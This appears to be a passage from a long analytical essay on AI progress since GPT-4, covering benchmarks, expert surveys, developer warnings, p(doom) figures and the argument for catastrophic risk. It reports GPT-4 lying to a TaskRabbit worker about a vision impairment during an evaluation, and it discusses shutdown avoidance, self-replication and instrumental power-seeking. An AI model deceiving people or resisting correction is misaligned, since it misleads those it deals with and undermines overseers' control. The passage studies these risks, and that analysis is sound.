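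Some researchers were more impressed by what GPT-4 did outside exams. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of the model. Their tests included asking it to draw a unicorn by writing code and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. Critics objected that the tests were informal, which the team admitted, and that outsiders could not repeat them on the same version. The examples are decent evidence that GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar requests, but they don't measure how far it had advanced.

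### Whether forecasters were surprised

If 2023 broke with a trend, forecasters who had followed the trend should have been surprised. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on several tests over the next four years. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025.

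Google's Minerva produced the MATH result and DeepMind's Chinchilla produced the MMLU result, both months before ChatGPT was released. The forecasters' big surprise therefore came in 2022, from research models that few people outside the field had heard of, and public awareness changed only when people had a product to try.

Forecasters who looked closely at one task did better. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% on a practice version of the multiple-choice section, where guessing would give 25%. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time, which suggested that a slightly better model would score much higher. In December 2022 the researchers predicted that a model would soon pass the section, and GPT-4 had done so by March 2023.

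### The AI Impacts survey

Experts' longer-term expectations of AI did change over the year. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the last survey, which went to people who had published at six leading venues in 2022. The researchers received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they could reach. Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions, and many questions came in more than one wording.

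The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of dates and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. That date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their first competitors all appeared in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and are the obvious explanation for the change. The 2023 survey covered more venues than the 2022 one, but respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

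Expectations about particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Some of the dates already look far too late. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

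The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents who named the year when the chance would reach a given level put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116 instead of 2047, although occupations consist of tasks. The specific date of 2047 therefore deserves little weight. But the 2022 survey used the same wordings, so they do not easily explain why the dates moved between the surveys. The date for all occupations also moved, by 48 years.

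Answers about extinction barely changed. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% |
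| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. On a more general question about the effects of human-level AI, the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes a chance of at least 10%. So in 2023 researchers expected powerful AI much sooner than they had in 2022, but were hardly more inclined to think it would be disastrous.

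In the table, extinction from losing control of AI received higher estimates than extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues had assigned them at random. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The phrase about disempowerment also covers futures in which people survive, so an answer of 5% does not mean a 5% chance that everyone dies.

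Wording can have far larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of other unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers may be less swayed by wording because they are used to numbers, but Grace and colleagues did not give them such examples.

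The low response rate is a smaller problem. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, and respondents who had thought more about its risks gave higher estimates. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered a $50 reward. They found no sign of a large bias where they checked. They also accept that being skilled at building AI does not make someone skilled at forecasting. The survey is good evidence that many researchers, including many who had no AI company to promote, took extinction seriously, but it is poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

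### GPT-4 in a longer series

Individual tests are a poor way to follow progress over many years, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models get nearly everything right on easy ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the length of tasks instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out the right kind of file from a list, and others took many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted this curve:

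p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. When t equals the model's time horizon, h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

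The next table uses METR's original values, as collected in *AI Doubling Rate*, with the growth since the model in the row above.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Growth | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 3.7 times | 248 days |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 4.1 times | 323 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 8.9 times | 115 days |
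| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 6.6 minutes | 1.2 times | about 1,350 days |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about 3.4 times in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it grew almost nine times. Growth had been slow before GPT-3.5, however, and was even slower after GPT-4. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled every 210 days, almost exactly the long-run rate, so GPT-4 looks more like a return to the trend after two slow years than a departure from it.

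Even the ninefold gain is doubtful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) changed some of the tasks and lowered the estimate of GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes, with a range of 1.6 to 6.9. That would make the gain about sixfold, but METR did not retest GPT-3.5. The estimates for the oldest models come largely from a separate set of one-step tasks lasting up to 30 seconds, while GPT-4's depends more on longer tasks. Success rates change abruptly where the two sets meet, at about one minute, and the horizons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fall on either side of that point.

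Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take two minutes and tasks that take 30. A slightly better model can therefore complete much longer tasks within that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. It is hard to establish that GPT-4 was a capability jump, in the strict sense of a larger rise than the earlier trend predicted, even on the measure that seems to show it best.

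### Faster progress since 2024

A broader measure also shows slow progress after GPT-4. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale, which the research group Epoch AI uses in a rescaled form for its capability index. Chess ratings can compare players who have never met, as long as they have opponents in common. In the same way, two models that took different tests can be compared through models that took both. The formula is:

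score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%.

The best models gained 0.55 units a year on average. In the 15 months after GPT-4's release, the best score among the models Ho and colleagues list rose only from 1.60 to 1.81, a gain of 0.21 compared with about 0.7 at the average rate. People who concluded in early 2024 that progress had stalled were therefore partly right about the preceding year. But the best score then rose by 0.84 in the 14 months to GPT-5, compared with about 0.6 at the average rate.

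Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures of progress, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the capability index and METR's horizons, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one, two to three times as steep, for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly covered programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

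METR's revised time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They did worse at tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

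AI may now be helping to speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

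Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such claims about speed because nobody has shown that one more doubling of a time horizon, or one more unit on an index, is always the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. On this view, these measures can show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but not that the improvement was larger than the one before. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to claims of a leap in 2023 and claims of a steady trend. The case for an acceleration since 2024 is stronger because several measures agree on it. METR's doubling times also change little when the method changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a large systematic error could change the horizons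 themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasters still find it hard to tell a striking new model from a change in the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for its predecessor. Cotra (2026) then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but the comparison is loose because METR used a different set of tasks.

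## What the developers said in 2023, and what their words claimed

The people building the most capable models publicly described their fears between February and May 2023. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by Altman (2023), appeared on 24 February. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) followed on 8 March, and OpenAI released the *GPT-4 System Card* with the model on 14 March. Hinton's interviews about leaving Google began on 1 May, and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared on 30 May. These statements named different harms and causes, and none gave a probability of disaster.

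| Who spoke | Harm | Cause | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, for OpenAI | "Grievous harm to the world", perhaps existential | Misuse, accidents and loss of control | None |
| Anthropic | Catastrophe | Loss of control, innocent mistakes, and races between companies or countries | Very large effects "possibly in the coming decade"; no probability |
| OpenAI, on GPT-4 | Help with weapons, propaganda and hacking, among others | Mostly misuse; testers also looked for signs of loss of control | A model that already existed; no probability |
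| Hinton | From misinformation to the end of humanity | Misuse and loss of control | Machines "very close" to human intelligence; no probability |
| Signatories of the extinction statement | Extinction | Not stated | None |

### Warnings about future systems

Altman was writing about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He expected great benefits from it and thought that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. The worst harms he described could come from a superintelligent system acting against people's interests or from an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

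Altman wrote that some people in the field think these risks are fictitious, and that OpenAI would be delighted if they turned out to be right, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". This is a promise about OpenAI's behaviour, and it is compatible with almost any belief about how likely a catastrophe is. The promise is also hard to check, because Altman said that OpenAI would change its plans for releasing models if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but did not say what evidence would show that it had.

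*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared this to an oil company that has no regrets about its past, plans to keep pumping, and promises to handle climate change superbly at some indefinite future date. Altman argued for releasing models in the meantime because if people get used to gradually stronger systems, governments have time to write rules and developers can learn from small failures, so that nobody has only one chance to get it right. His argument depends on the failures of weak systems resembling those of strong ones. It also assumes that each release doesn't make competitors hurry, a risk OpenAI itself worried about when it released GPT-4.

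In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with two colleagues, called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts' skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It mentioned "the possibility of existential risk" without estimating how likely it was.

Anthropic argued that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual work within a decade, because the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year and larger models had been more capable. It thought its overall picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong. It admitted that its own work might bias it, and that people who say they are working on one of the biggest developments in history have nearly always been mistaken.

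If progress was that fast, Anthropic saw two reasons to worry. One was that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. A chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people supervising a system more competent than themselves would be in the same position. The other was that rapid change could disrupt economies and the balance of power, and push companies or countries into deploying systems they had no good reason to trust.

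Anthropic then described three scenarios for how hard the problem might be:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are then misuse, automation and shifts in international power.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large enough scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
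- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's task would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

Anthropic did not assign probabilities to these scenarios, and it warned that they could be hard to tell apart because the worst ones might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If someone thinks the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely, and both predict that today's chatbots will behave well, then seeing well-behaved chatbots should not change that person's odds. Anthropic therefore planned to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. It still meant to work on frontier models, partly because it thought that many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level.

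### What OpenAI found in GPT-4

The *GPT-4 System Card* reports tests of an existing model. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers, and some of them tested an early version with few safeguards.

To test the weapons risk, the experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, and its help was most likely to be useful to people without scientific training. But many of its answers were wrong in places or too vague to use, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Anyone making a weapon would also need materials and laboratory equipment. In a separate test, a chemist gave GPT-4 tools including a scientific literature search and a chemical catalogue, and it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The chemist ordered one. The supplier required a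 university or laboratory address, yet the package arrived at the chemist's home, and OpenAI could not tell whether this was a mistake.

The results for other kinds of misuse were similarly mixed. GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It wrote convincing phishing emails when given background information on the target. It could explain weaknesses in short programs but was poor at turning them into working attacks.

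The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for loss of control. It set the model up to run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested whether, with a little money and a cloud account, it could earn more, copy itself and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 could not do this. In one task, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This is decent evidence that a model can produce a useful lie during an assigned task, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 had aims of its own.

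The centre had tested earlier versions of GPT-4 and could not train them further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and allowing such training, but it released the model before either had happened.

OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the release might affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released the model without waiting the additional six months. In March 2023 it had evidence of modest dangers in the model it was selling. Its most serious warnings were about systems it had not built, and these tests could not confirm or refute them.

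### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was 75 when he resigned from Google. On the day the news broke, Fortune (2023) quoted him on misuse: "It is hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors". He partly regretted his life's work, but consoled himself that somebody else would have done it. Early reports implied that he had left to attack Google. He denied this in a reply reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), saying that Google had acted very responsibly and that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

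Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. In another interview, later quoted in Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views. MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the reasons he gave at a conference two days after the first interview appeared. Language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. When one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can know it at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

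He feared that someone would eventually let such systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems would find control over people useful for almost any purpose. He thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He had no solution. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing.

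Hinton's change of mind carries some weight because he knew the technology extremely well and had previously expected much slower progress. But he changed his mind because of a comparison between brains and neural networks. That comparison bears on how intelligent machines may become, and is much weaker evidence that they would seek control.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

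Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He also thought that many people in the field had voiced their worries only in private. The centre hoped to create common knowledge, so that worried people would know of each other's worry and know that others knew of theirs. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, gave a less flattering explanation for the chief executives' signatures, which was that the sentence made their technology seem powerful and committed them to nothing that might limit their later choices. Both explanations can be true, since a text vague enough to unite people who disagree also commits a company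 to little.

**"Mitigating"** a risk means reducing it. Someone who wanted to halt AI development could sign the statement, as could someone who wanted to continue it and spend more on safety research. The word implies that people can reduce the risk.

The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" implies that there is a risk, but does not specify how large it is, when it might arise or whether the cause would be misuse or loss of control. The statement also does not cover a permanent dictatorship. Within days, the security expert Schneier, who had signed, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and worth taking seriously without panic. The number of signatures is therefore not an exact count of people who believed that AI might kill everyone.

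**"Should be a global priority"** is a claim about what the world ought to do. It places no particular duty on the signatory's own company, and "a" leaves room for other priorities. An executive could sign the statement and start training a larger model the next day without contradicting it, though doing so might look odd.

**"Alongside"** puts AI on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't mean that the three are equally likely or equally bad. A signatory might put the chance of extinction at only one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of eight million lives, enough to belong on such a list. The heading of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

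Over 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it was published, according to Roose. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him. Executives at Microsoft and Google also signed. So did more than 100 professors of AI, some from Chinese universities, and people outside the field, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia. Because academics signed it too, the statement is hard to dismiss as a company campaign.

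According to the press release, Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun was among those missing, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, both signed. A week later Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected signatories such as Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Elon Musk's name was missing too, even though he had warned about AI for years and had signed the March letter asking for a pause, so a missing name, like a signature, is uncertain evidence of what someone believed.

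### Personal probabilities of doom

People in AI often state their fears as a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. This number expresses a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, such as an insurer's figure for how often houses burn down. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

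In January 2023, Altman described his worst case as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT...*), but did not say how likely it was. Other leaders and senior researchers have given figures, many of them after 2023.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25%, also given as 10–25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | AI destroying humanity |
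| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |

These figures are less comparable than they look. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he said he hated the term. He then gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". That leaves no chance of anything in between, so the numbers are a way of speaking rather than the result of a calculation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "pretty high" without giving a number.

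The period an estimate covers also makes a large difference. Hubinger, who leads a team studying how to make AI safe, wrote in September 2026 that his figure was for the next decade. If a risk of 10% per decade continued for a century, the chance of surviving all ten decades would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the total risk would be 65%. Someone who says 10% for the whole century is therefore much less worried than Hubinger.

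Hubinger's post supported a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 110 million views. Many readers were shocked that such estimates were routine inside the companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that in a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone would board a plane with those odds. Hinton has said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun agrees that they are guesses, but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

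### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard these estimates. They think that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases or from a reliable theory. Car insurers use past accidents, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are little help in predicting whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide.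 Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

To assess forecasters' judgment, Narayanan and Kapoor examine a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting other events, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

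A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never answers below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two would differ on only about one event in a hundred, and their scores would differ very little. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the same penalty as language model training, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better if they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect their scores much more equally and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, still an unrealistic number for two people.

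Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to err upwards, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there may be biases in the other direction, but put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

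Probabilities may not even be a clear way to express concern. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They would prefer experts to state their fears in words, and they call the extinction statement "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it.

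Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The best reply came from a reader of their essay, who asked whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader thought that policies should also do well if the risk is high. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to choose a policy, because leaving AI alone is also a decision.

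Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that a p(doom) usually includes a guess about what precautions people will take. If everyone expects astronomers to deflect an approaching asteroid, the probability of disaster will be low, but someone still needs to deflect it. For AI, it is hard even to define "no precautions", because companies want controllable products for ordinary commercial reasons.

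How much the unreliability matters depends on how much harm the policy would do. Suppose a testing requirement would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths, by delaying useful products, but would cut the chance of eight billion deaths by a tenth. It would be worthwhile if that chance were above about one in 80,000, which is far below the median of either group in the tournament. A long moratorium that halved the risk, but did as much harm as 100 million deaths by delaying medicine and growth, would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2.5%. That moratorium would be justified at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against the moratorium than against the tests.

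## The argument that more capable models could cause a catastrophe

A personal probability of doom is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Few of the people who warned of catastrophe in 2023 set out their reasoning in full, but most of it comes down to four premises:

1. AI models will keep getting more capable.
2. Developers cannot reliably make capable models pursue what the developers intend.
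3. Sufficiently capable models, or people using them, would have the means to cause mass harm.
4. Competition leaves developers too little time to make the models safe.

If all four premises are true, the risk is too large to ignore, even if nobody can measure it. The evidence for the first has become much stronger since 2023. Some leading models have now also acted against their developers' intentions, and some models have broken into well-protected test networks. The claim that this could lead to mass death or a permanent loss of human control still rests on extrapolation.

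### Misuse needs fewer premises than loss of control

The argument that loss of control could cause a catastrophe needs all four premises. The argument about misuse doesn't need the second, because a perfectly obedient model can still help a terrorist. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two dangers also assume different levels of ability. A model can spread expert knowledge about weapons without matching people at most other things, whereas scenarios in which AI pursues its own goals typically assume human-level AI or superintelligence. So someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away can still worry about misuse.

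The argument about misuse also depends on only part of the fourth premise. A terrorist could get a dangerous model if at least one developer released it without adequate safeguards or let someone steal it, whether or not researchers had had time to work out how to give models the right goals. Suppose ten developers have such models and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in one of these ways. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Amodei raised this problem in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate subcommittee that July. Even if responsible developers did everything right, he wrote, bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model or adapt one that anybody can download.

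### Whether models will keep getting more capable

Amodei also gave the senators figures to support the first premise. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and better algorithms were doubling the value of each calculation about once a year. He proposed multiplying the three together as a rough measure of an AI system's power, which gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times in three years. The range is very wide, and as the record of forecasting shows, nobody could predict which abilities the extra computation would bring.

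Yann LeCun thought it would bring much less than Amodei expected. In talks in 2023 he argued that language models have a basic flaw because they write one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being right. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun also argued that text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world works, and that language models cannot really plan.

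The formula is correct, but models don't meet its conditions. A model can correct a mistake by rereading its work, or by running a program it has written and seeing an error message. Developers have trained reasoning models to do this since 2024. METR (2026) reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can now recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. LeCun's conclusion about long tasks was therefore wrong, at least for programming. His doubts about the physical world are harder to judge, because a programming error can show up within seconds, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks.

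Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that models will improve, but argue that the effects will take decades, as they did with electricity, because companies must build products, people must learn to use them and industries must reorganise. A hospital that waits years before trusting a new system delays AI's dangers as well as its benefits.

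This is a good reply to predictions that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years. It is much less reassuring about catastrophes, because criminals don't have a hospital's reasons to wait, and AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it. They already use their models to develop the next ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from this practice was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

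Of the four premises, the first has held up best. Like any claim about future models, it is a forecast, but rapid progress has continued for the three years since 2023.

### Whether a badly trained model would seek power

The people who gave the warnings agreed on the second premise. Amodei told the Senate that AI systems were hard to control even when developers made safety a priority, and that it was hard to find out what bad behaviour a model was capable of without releasing it widely. Unreliable software is normally only a nuisance, so the argument uses an idea called instrumental convergence to explain how AI that is hard to control could cause a catastrophe.

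More money and computing power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. So would staying switched on, because the agent cannot pursue its goal once someone has turned it off. If developers get a powerful system's goal slightly wrong, the system might therefore gather resources and resist correction. Hinton had this in mind when he said that control over people would be useful to AI systems for almost any purpose.

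Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning runs together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim in the list leads to a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Thorstad, a philosopher, agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals is not enough either. By the usual definitions, a system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones people want it to have, so a system that cared slightly too much about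 people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the systems care so little about people that they would accept humanity's loss of power to achieve their other goals.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, dates from 2021. It defines the power an agent has in a given situation, or state, as

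Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent already has. E is the average over all the rewards the agent's designers might have chosen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor in front keeps the result finite. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of distributing rewards among states, an agent has at least as much power where it has more options, and it has no options once it is switched off.

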